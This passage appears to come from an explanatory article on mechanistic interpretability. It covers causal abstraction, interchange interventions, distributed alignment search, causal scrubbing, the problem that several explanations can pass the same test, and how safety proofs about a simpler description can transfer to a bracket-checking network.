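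This difference doesn't affect the safety property from the first section, because no D4 string begins with ba. But if the network follows the program, someone who used it as a bracket checker and looked only at whether the last position allowed the string to end would accept ba. Checking every symbol avoids the mistake, since both descriptions forbid b at the start. For the same reason, a test that checks every symbol can give a perfect score to a network with no dead state.

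### Easy to check, hard to match

The main advantage of an automaton is that a computer can check it completely. The D4 machine has six states and twelve transitions. It satisfies the safety property for strings of every length because the label of its depth-4 state does not include `a`. Comparing two six-state machines requires checking at most 36 pairs of states. Code recovered from a machine can be just as easy to check. Michaud and colleagues, for example, used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their extracted adder works for binary numbers of any length. As with the bracket rule, a proof about the code does not by itself show that the network is correct.

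One objection is that a transformer may reach the right state by a method very unlike the machine's. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to report the order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. The evidence fitted a method in which each layer combines the effects of neighboring blocks of rearrangements, so the blocks double in length with each layer. The researchers found no sign that the models updated the order one step at a time. Some models also first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Accuracy fell steeply once sequences exceeded roughly the training length, a limit the ideal machine does not have.

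For brackets, each block acts as a rule that maps every state to a resulting state. The block ab leaves depths 0 to 3 unchanged and sends depth 4 to the dead state, while ba leaves depths 1 to 4 unchanged and sends depth 0 to the dead state. A network that combined blocks would store such rules at its intermediate layers, so someone looking there for the current depth might not find it. But transformers vary in this respect, and Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model does carry a running estimate of its position. Erasing the position information at earlier steps made the current intersection harder to read, while erasing the record of past moves did not.

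The number of states can also become unmanageable. With two kinds of brackets, the machine has to track the kind of each open bracket, in order. This takes 31 states plus the dead state at a maximum depth of four, and more than 2 × 10^15 at a depth of 50. The taxi machine needs a state for every combination of current intersection and destination, about 21 million.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with automata whose transitions carry numerical weights in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Their method builds a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. The table has 2,047 rows for two symbols and a maximum length of ten, but 2.5 billion rows for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two. They have not been able to run the method on real transformers.

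Even when the machine is small, somebody has to establish that it matches the network. Da Silva and Yovine replace the equivalence query with random sampling, which gives a precise but limited guarantee. At the i-th query they draw

n = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random test cases. If the machine passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ it disagrees with the network on no more than a share ε of cases from the same distribution. With both values set to 0.005, the first query takes about 1,200 cases. If the network departed from the machine on one case in a million, the machine would pass that query 99.9 percent of the time.

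## Causal abstraction: testing whether a description is true of the network

Random sampling compares only the outputs of a machine and a network, and even perfect agreement would not show that they use the same method. To add 1, 3 and 5, one network might start with 1 + 3 and another with 3 + 5, and both would answer 9.

To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change something inside the network and watch the output. *Causal abstraction* makes this idea precise. Roughly, a description is true of a network if changing a quantity in the description always has the same effect as changing the activations that stand for it.

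### Causal models and abstraction maps

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a *causal model* as a set of variables, each with its possible values and a *mechanism* that computes its value from the others. An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, and everything that depends on the variable changes accordingly. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each activation.

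We call the network L, for low-level, and the simpler description H, for high-level. An *abstraction map* links the two by assigning each variable X of H a group of activations in L and a function π_X that converts the group's values into a value of X. The groups do not overlap, and they leave out any activations that H does not represent.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. A network receives two pairs of binary digits and reports whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. H has one variable for "the first pair matches", one for "the second pair matches", and an output that compares them. In the network, two neurons deal with the first pair:

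h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1).

Both h1 and h2 are 0 if the digits are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1. The map therefore translates h1 = h2 as "matches" and anything else as "differs", so (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the same value.

H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if, for every intervention i that sets whole groups of activations,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Here τ turns a full state of the network into a state of H by applying all the functions π_X at once, and ω translates the intervention in the same way. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state of H as translating the intervention and carrying it out on H. It covers only settings to which the map assigns a meaning, which in practice are those that some input produces.

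### One interchange, worked by hand

The easiest way to get such settings is to take them from another input. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input while setting chosen activations to the values they take on a source input. This is a form of patching, which is also used to trace circuits, but here H predicts exactly what the output should be.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = x + y, keeps z separate, and then adds S and z. The base input is [1, 3, 5] and the source input is [4, 5, 6].

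1. On the base input, H computes S = 4 and the output 4 + 5 = 9.
2. On the source input, H computes S = 9 and the output 9 + 6 = 15.
3. Putting the source's S into the base run changes H's output to 9 + 5 = 14.
4. The experimenter makes the same swap in the network, using the neuron suspected of holding S, and checks whether the output is 14.

Other hypotheses about the neuron lead to other predictions:

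| If the neuron holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| y + z | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| x alone | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The whole sum | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

A result of 12 could come from either y + z or x alone. Changing the source to [4, 5, 7] would distinguish them, because y + z would then give 13, while x alone would still give 12. A proper test therefore needs many pairs of inputs.

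*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and H agree:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[L(b, s) = H(b, s)].

The sum runs over all pairs of a base b and a source s in a dataset D. L(b, s) and H(b, s) are the outputs on b after the swap from s, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. When every source equals its base, the swaps change nothing and the formula gives ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still have a low IIA for a particular H.

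Even a perfect IIA is weaker than constructive abstraction because IIA compares only final outputs. Erik Jenner and co-authors point out in a comparison of such tests that H could contain invented mechanisms without lowering its score, as long as they never affect the output. IIA is also an average, so it can hide rare failures.

### Circuits, programs and automata as high-level models

Causal abstraction is a relation between two models, so it is not an alternative to the descriptions in the earlier sections. Any of them can serve as H if written as variables and mechanisms.

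Each line of a program becomes a variable that depends on earlier lines. An automaton becomes a chain in which the state at each position depends on the previous state and the current symbol. For a circuit, Geiger and colleagues use only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that indicates whether the connections outside the circuit are cut. The circuit is faithful if the behavior persists when those connections are cut. This H has no variables for what the circuit computes between input and output.

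For the bracket network, the simplest H has a single variable between input and output, the current depth d. The tests below are worked examples based on the recovered rule, not published experiments. If the network follows the rule exactly, the attention head's output at the last position contains the three shares, and the abstraction map is

d = (share of a − share of b) / (share of the marker).

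After aaab, the shares of a, b and the marker are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so d is 2. Suppose the base is ab, which may be followed by a or the end, and the source is aaab. Replacing all three of the base's shares with the source's should make the network allow a and b next, as H predicts for depth 2.

A test that used strings of only one length would wrongly accept the difference between the shares of a and b as enough to represent depth. With aabb as the base and aaaa as the source, swapping only this difference works. The marker's share is 1/5 in both strings, so d becomes 4 and the network rejects another a. With ab as the base and the same source, the marker's share stays at 1/3, so d becomes 2.4 and the network allows another a, although H predicts that it should not.

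The automaton also predicts that changing one state affects all later states, because each state depends on the one before it. Suppose the base is abab, and we replace the depth after its third symbol, which is 1, with the depth after aaa, which is 3. The final b should then lead to depth 2, so the automaton predicts that a and b are allowed. But the network has only one layer, and at the fourth position its head attends directly to the symbols. The third symbol is a in both strings, so the swap cannot affect the fourth position, and the network still allows a or the end. The swap therefore shows that the network and the automaton work differently, which their outputs on valid strings cannot show.

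### Finding the variable in the network

The recovered program shows where the bracket network keeps the depth. In most networks, researchers have to search for a variable, and often no group of neurons fits because the network spreads the variable over many of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neurons that store x1 and x2 on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94 x1 + 0.34 x2 and y2 = −0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2.

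Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 on the base input, and x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 on the source input. Replacing the base value of x1 with its source value should give x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. Swapping the neuron y1 instead gives a state that represents x1 = 0.44 and x2 = −0.20, which no input produces. The correct procedure is to undo the 20-degree rotation, swap the first coordinate, and reapply the rotation.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a suitable rotation from examples. It keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for k perpendicular directions of length one, which form the rows of a matrix R. The swap is

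h_new = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and the source. This replaces the part of h_b that lies along the k directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swap match H's predictions as closely as possible, and the experimenter then measures IIA on new pairs. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used DAS to look for a variable much like depth, a running count in small sequence models, by making swaps at single steps of the sequence.

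### Adding three numbers in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied DAS to a real version of the addition example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, giving 1,000 possible inputs. For each of the 12 layers, they tested seven hypotheses about what the residual stream holds: one of the three numbers, the sum of one of the three pairs, or the total. Each search used 256,000 training examples. Searches with 64, 128 and 256 directions gave similar results, and the results below use 256.

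Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be located separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, only the total could be located. Between those layers, all the hypotheses about single numbers and pairs were only partly accurate. Among the pairs, x + y did best, probably because x is already available when the model processes y, but z is not. So the model does not add the first two numbers in one separate step and the third in another.

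The total had perfect accuracy at every layer, but this result is uninformative. If the swapped directions carry everything that affects the output, the swap always turns the base's answer into the source's. The depth test has the same weakness, because H's output depends only on d, so copying the whole residual stream at the last position would also pass.

Partial scores are hard to interpret. If 70 percent of the swaps succeed, H might be mostly right, or it might be a misleading account of the network. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different hypotheses cover different inputs. On a second task, using logical expressions with 64 possible inputs, one combination of two hypotheses covered 88 percent of the inputs with perfect IIA, while each hypothesis alone covered less than half. But their algorithm assigns inputs to hypotheses by which swaps succeed, so some of the improvement comes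 from that selection. It also doesn't explain why the network would treat the inputs differently.

### The search for a carry

Several groups have looked in larger models for the carry in addition, the variable that records whether a column of digits adds up to more than 9. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports an apparent success in the middle layers of a Llama model. But in the test pairs, the carry always went together with the tens digit of the answer, and *MIB* suggests that the swap probably moved that digit instead.

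*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) matched four-digit problems in pairs so that swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. The swap produced the predicted answer on only 1.6 percent of new problems in one version of a language model and 12.5 percent in another. Either the models had no carry variable at the chosen location or the search failed to find it.

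Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even a swap that works can be misleading. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which gets 99.1 percent of two-digit additions right. An ordinary rotation did not reliably locate the carry, so they used a slightly more flexible map that could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. This map worked well at layer 20. In a successful swap, 27 + 64 receives the carry value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, and the model's answer changes from 91 to 81.

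But the map had joined two directions that the model apparently does not connect. One direction separates problems with a carry from problems without one, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Removing both left the model's accuracy at 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of directions. The model therefore seems to rely on them very little for addition, although other parts may have compensated. This result is a good reason to follow a successful swap with a removal test.

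### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, instead tests changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is that certain activations represent depth, the experimenter replaces them with activations from another string of the same depth, such as aabb in place of ab. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant are replaced with activations from random strings. The hypothesis passes if the network behaves as before. Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced.

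In causal scrubbing, H determines only which replacements are allowed. It does not have to produce an output comparable to the network's, which is convenient if the explanation concerns something other than that output, such as the loss. The disadvantage is that a hypothesis can go untested if it claims too much. Jenner and co-authors give the example of an explanation in which every part of the network stores all the information it receives.

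A version of this for the adding network shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose neuron P holds x + y and neuron Q holds z, but someone claims that P and Q each store all three numbers and that the output adds x from P to y and z from Q. On [1, 3, 5], causal scrubbing may replace the neurons' values only with values from an input that has the same three numbers, which is [1, 3, 5] itself, so nothing changes and the false claim passes. An interchange intervention on P with [4, 5, 6] as the source refutes the claim. Under the claim, the output should be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, but the network outputs 14.

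Causal scrubbing also compares average outputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas IIA counts every error. But scrubbing is stricter in one respect. If one part of the network feeds several later parts, scrubbing makes a separate copy for each and can give every copy values from a different input. The resulting mixtures of activations can expose mistakes that ordinary interchange interventions miss, but the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Jenner hopes that stricter tests select explanations that generalize better to unfamiliar inputs, but adds that nobody really knows how much they do.

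### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about brains and other physical systems: what makes it true that a system carries out a computation? An early answer was that it does so if one can pair its states with the computation's so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that this condition is far too easy to meet. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and one could label them with the successive states of almost any finite-state machine.

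David Chalmers responded with the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components instead of a single item. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect each other in the way the automaton's rules specify. A binary adder, for example, could have one component for the current digit and one for the carry. Labeling the states of a whole rock would not make it an adder, because the rock would also need separate parts that affect each other as the digit and the carry do.

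Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to define what "mirror" means here. The components become variables in a causal model. They say a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of the system after a *translation*, which is a reversible change of variables such as a rotation. The translation is necessary for trained networks. In one that had learned a version of the matching-pairs task, researchers found no groups of neurons that played the roles of the computation's variables, but they found the variables after applying a rotation. The account compares two causal models, so anyone who applies it to a brain must first describe the brain as a causal model.

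Whether a system implements a computation depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit for the matching-pairs task with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four digits. The output copies D2 and ignores D1. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can derive this because the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. Replacing D2 with this derived value translates the circuit into the step-by-step algorithm that judges each pair and then compares the results. Intervening on the translated variables is awkward, however, because making the first pair "match" requires setting D1 to true and also changing D2 so that it depends only on the second pair.

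Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the step-by-step algorithm. If any translation were allowed, almost any network that solves a task would implement every algorithm for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept such cases as implementation, because an experimenter can use even a strange translation to control the system. They add that an implementation may still be a poor explanation, since a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. This is more likely if the algorithm's variables correspond to parts that the system itself uses. For instance, a child who solves the task with a general method for judging sameness should also succeed when arrows replace the original shapes.

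Their account of representation raises a further difficulty. For activations to represent something, they must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for them to be wrong. Suppose the bracket network treats some long string with four open brackets as if only three were open. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the choice of H. The network misrepresents the depth if H's variable is the true depth, but a different H, with a variable that equals three on that string, would fit the network better and imply no mistake. Treating the result as a mistake therefore means preferring the simpler H despite its worse fit, which is reasonable for explaining the network's method but not for checking the safety property.

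## When several descriptions pass the same test

The tests in the last section check whether a description fits a network, but not whether an incompatible description would fit equally well. This leads to a worrying argument:

1. An explanation of a network's method should single out what the network actually does.
2. Incompatible explanations of the same network pass the accepted tests.
3. Passing those tests therefore does not establish what the network does.

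Two different explanations can be compatible. For example, the finite-state machine can describe which bracket strings are legal while the counting program describes the network's method. The second premise is about explanations that answer the same question at the same level of detail but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Every explanation of a very small network

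In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the second premise by trying every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then used the two usual strategies for explaining a network.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. When every possible subnetwork was run on its own, with everything else deleted, 85 of them computed XOR without error. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit, and it was accepted if the gates were consistent with the neurons' activations at every step. The 85 circuits had 45,543 acceptable interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

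The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The two XOR formulas tested were "at least one input is 1, and not both are" and "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". Both reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and there were 159 ways of matching their gates to neurons.

A single neuron can have two readings because its activation is a number, and the reader chooses where to divide the high values from the low ones. In another XOR network of the same size, one first-layer neuron behaved like this:

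| Inputs | Activation | Read as NOR (cut at 0.321) | Read as NAND (cut at −0.003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

NOR means "neither input is 1", and NAND means "the inputs are not both 1". A second neuron in the same layer followed the same pattern. XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so one can read either neuron as NAND and the other as NOR. One circuit containing these neurons had 24 acceptable readings, 12 with the first neuron as NAND and 12 with the second as NAND.

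Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement. The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, up to about four, presumably because it had less spare capacity.

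There are reasons to expect the same problem in larger models, even though these networks are tiny and deleting everything outside a circuit is a crude test. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues more generally that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that some very different ones must produce almost the same output scores. If the margin between the top two scores is larger than the remaining difference between the circuits' scores, those circuits also make the same prediction. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that they are common among the circuits researchers find. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models.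 Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

The placements in the XOR network used individual neurons. Distributed alignment search is more flexible because it can rotate the activations first, and the definition of causal abstraction allows maps that are more flexible still. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any invertible map is allowed at each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

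- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as strings of text do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

In rough outline, the proof relies on different inputs always producing different activations, which means the activations identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself, calculating the value of any variable and storing it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map has to convert the coordinates back into activations, and the third assumption ensures that some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

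The bracket network gives an example, worked out here from the recovered rule. Suppose someone claims that the network splits the depth into two parts, q and r, and then adds them. Part q is 2 if at least two brackets are open and 0 otherwise, and r is the rest of the depth. Both parts are 0 on the base string aabb and 2 on the source string aaaa. Replacing only the base's q with the source's should then give depth 2, so a and b should be allowed.

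Nothing in the recovered rule corresponds to q. But an unrestricted map can read the depth from the activations and split it into q and r. After the swap, it can return the activations for a string of depth 2, such as aaab. The network then allows both a and b, so the false claim passes. A swap along the direction that carries the depth would copy the full depth of 4, and the network would allow only b.

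Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using small invertible neural networks. They started with the matching-pairs task from the last section, but used vectors instead of binary digits. They tested the hypothesis that the network judges each pair separately and then compares the results. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the two judgments are no longer separate there. With the flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even on an untrained network. For another hypothesis, that the network first copies one of the vectors, IIA stayed near 50 percent with every map. They attribute this to the limited size of their maps.

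The next experiments used Pythia, a family of open language models, and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The algorithm had one internal variable, recording whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the flexible maps achieved perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. These results go beyond the theorem, since an untrained model does not solve the task.

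However, the learned maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map learned from examples will work on new examples.

### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

The theorem resembles Putnam and Searle's objection about the rock. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Putnam's version, which concerns automata without inputs or outputs, and Searle's, which extends to any program and any sufficiently complex object, such as a wall. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses a similar argument about a waterfall. Someone could label its initial and final states so that the falling water represents a game of chess, but the person choosing the labels would be doing the computing, as in Putnam's and Searle's versions.

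A stricter test than matching a single sequence of states is to require that the system would also have behaved correctly from other starting states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) recounts Putnam's answer that even a rock can pass this test if we may define its states arbitrarily, for example by joining unrelated physical conditions with "or". Interchange interventions test this kind of "what if" claim, and the theorem shows that arbitrary maps defeat them too.

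The result for networks is less extreme than Putnam's in one way. His rock needs no inputs or outputs, but the theorem assumes a network that already gives the right answers, so only how it computes them is open to interpretation.

### The dead salmon test

One way to detect an empty explanation is to apply the same method to a system with nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

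*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. Some of its activations correlated with whether a movie review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations. A harder problem is an effect that is larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. For instance, a classifier may succeed because the activations carry information about the words in the review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

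The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with copies whose weights are random. If the trained network scores higher than all B copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below the usual 5 percent threshold. For large models, some controls take less compute, such as re-randomizing one block of layers or shuffling the labels. By this standard, a perfect IIA on a trained Pythia model is not evidence for the description if the same kind of map also achieves it on an untrained one.

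A random control cannot show which of two explanations is right, because both might outperform it. It can also be misleading if the random network happens to do the task. Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations in untrained networks, but those networks happened to compute the logic gate being explained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation e as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what it would output after a certain swap. Its error is

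L(e) = the average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures the difference between two answers. An explanation is *identifiable* if it alone has the lowest error, apart from differences that one has agreed to ignore. When every question is an interchange intervention and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, L is simply 1 − IIA. If some explanation answers every question correctly, dropping questions can never reduce the number of perfect explanations. Asking about more kinds of intervention may reduce it, but when a network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behavior, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

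### Restricting the maps

The most direct response to the theorem is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The Pythia experiments give this some support. As the largest model trained, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, whereas the IIA of the most flexible maps was nearly perfect from the start. The IIA of a linear map therefore depends at least partly on what the model has learned.

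But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may add structure that the model lacks. They may also miss information stored in a non-linear form, which researchers have found in some recurrent networks and language models. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because a restricted test may miss real structure and an unrestricted one is vacuous. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Testing on new names or sentences is also sensible, since it caught the overfitted maps.

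Still, the first premise does not fully hold. The 159 placements in the XOR network were incompatible even though they used no learned map. Requiring simple maps rules out the extreme case where every explanation fits, but several explanations can remain.

### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Perhaps many of the explanations that pass the same test are the same explanation in different forms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same *implementations*, meaning the networks that an interpretation correctly describes. They call two interpretations approximately equivalent if every implementation of one is close to some implementation of the other.

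Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva use a test called congruity, which compares two networks without interpreting either:

1. Make a variant of the first network by changing parts that do not matter for the task. The variant should have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the variant's activations are more similar to those of the first network or the second, where similarity means how well a linear map can convert one set into the other.
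3. Do the same with a variant of the second network, and repeat the whole procedure n times.

Let s be the number of times a variant is at least as close to its own original as to the other network. The score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

There are 2n comparisons. If the networks have the same interpretation, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If variants always resemble their own originals more, s is 2n and the score is 0.

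Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods were known. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs. On IOI, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier findings that the two families use different circuits, although two cross-family pairs of models were unexpectedly similar.

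The test still depends on the choices it was meant to avoid. Making variants requires knowing which parts do not matter, and for the language models that knowledge came from previously published circuits. If several circuits pass, each may give a different set of parts to vary. The definition also has to restrict which maps are allowed. Otherwise, nearly every network implements every interpretation, so all interpretations become equivalent.

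Experiments on whether different circuits are interchangeable have also given conflicting results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits discovered from varied inputs in Pythia models had different parts but performed the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Counting equivalent explanations as one may therefore help more when the differences come from the inputs than when they come from the method.

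### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they prefer those with other good qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this approach to neural networks. Their starting point is a case in which two teams studied the same model and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both apparently valid. They define a list of virtues, which includes the following:

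- *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if explanation E is true, P(data | E).
- *Precision* is the average of log P(data | E) over the data that E predicts. It is high when E makes narrow predictions.
- *Simplicity* can mean few parts, a short description, or a short program that generates the explanation.
- An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit increases log P(data | E) − k(E), where k(E) is its complexity.

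For the bracket network, "at least one symbol is always allowed" is accurate and simple but very imprecise. The counting rule is much more precise, and changing its four to a three would make it wrong.

Such virtues can eliminate bad explanations, but they do not always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity was not enough to single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. For example, the two readings of the XOR neurons are mirror images with NAND and NOR exchanged, and they have the same number of gates, so counting gates cannot distinguish them.

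The virtues can also conflict with the needs of a safety check. The bracket network doesn't follow the counting rule on a few long strings. Listing those strings as exceptions would make the rule slightly more accurate but much more complicated, so an explanation chosen for its simplicity would probably leave them out. A safety check needs to include them because they are where a fifth opening bracket might get through.

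A realist would add that one explanation is correct whether or not anybody can identify it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), the target is the network's "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. A faithful explanation must match the network's intermediate activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This is a reasonable goal, but comparing an explanation's symbols with activations requires a map between them, so we still have to decide which maps to allow. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

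Interventions can reveal some differences between networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that all computed parity with 100 percent accuracy. For each network, it measured the smallest group of units whose activations, when swapped, changed the answer as predicted more than 90 percent of the time. That group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. The networks therefore differed internally, although this kind of measurement does not identify a complete algorithm.

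### Accepting several explanations

The remaining reply is to give up the first premise. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. This is attractive for practical work, since an engineer who can correct an error by adjusting a few neurons does not need to show that no other explanation is possible.

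Tests of usefulness also need controls, because a random explanation might do just as well on the same task. Explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree on a later one. The counting rule and the finite-state machine give the same answers on all valid bracket strings but disagree about the string ba. Anyone who relies on one of several explanations should therefore check the cases where the explanations make different predictions.

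For safety, whether it matters that several descriptions pass the same test depends on what the explanation has to support. A proof like the one outlined earlier for a transcoder bounds the difference between the description's score for *a* and the bracket network's. It then shows that whenever four brackets are open, the description's score is negative by more than that bound, so the network's score must be negative too. The proof still holds if ten other descriptions pass the same tests, or if the chosen one gets the network's method wrong, because the bound applies however the network computes its score.

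A claim that a network has no other route to an output is much more vulnerable. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that produces a dangerous answer and disables that circuit. The tests show that the circuit is enough to produce the answer, but a second circuit might be enough too. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers. The auditor would have to show that, with the circuit disabled, the rest of the network cannot produce the answer on any input in the domain.

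## When a proof about a description is also a proof about the network

To show that a network can never produce a certain output, someone has to prove a statement about every input in the domain. Most networks are too large for a direct proof. The alternative is to prove the statement about a simpler description, then show that the network is close enough to that description for the result to hold for the network too.

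### Properties that one finite run can refute

The standard definition of a safety property comes from research on ordinary computer programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences. It is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

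for every σ ∉ P, there is a k such that σ₁…σ_k ρ ∉ P for every continuation ρ.

Tripakis (2019) calls σ₁…σ_k a *bad prefix* in *Safety and Liveness*. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is the rule that a system serves requests in the order they arrive. Once the system serves a later request before an earlier one, nothing it does afterward can undo the violation.

The toy bracket property has this form. Suppose the network generates a string by repeatedly adding a symbol that it allows. If it adds another a to aaaa, every continuation of that string contains the violation. But no finite run can refute the requirement that every generated string eventually ends, because the string might still end later. Alpern and Schneider call such a requirement a *liveness property*, and proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A useful system usually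 needs both, since a network that never allows any symbol would satisfy the toy safety property.

Safety proofs typically rely on an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For a finite-state machine, a computer can check the condition in each reachable state, as in RWTH Aachen's *Safety and Liveness Properties*. The D4 machine has only six states. The bracket network has no such list of states, so its proof has to use a description of the network.

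### The transfer argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The description satisfies the property.
2. On every input in the domain, each of the network's scores is within δ of the description's score.
3. An error of δ is too small to change the description's verdict on any of those inputs.

It follows that the network satisfies the property.

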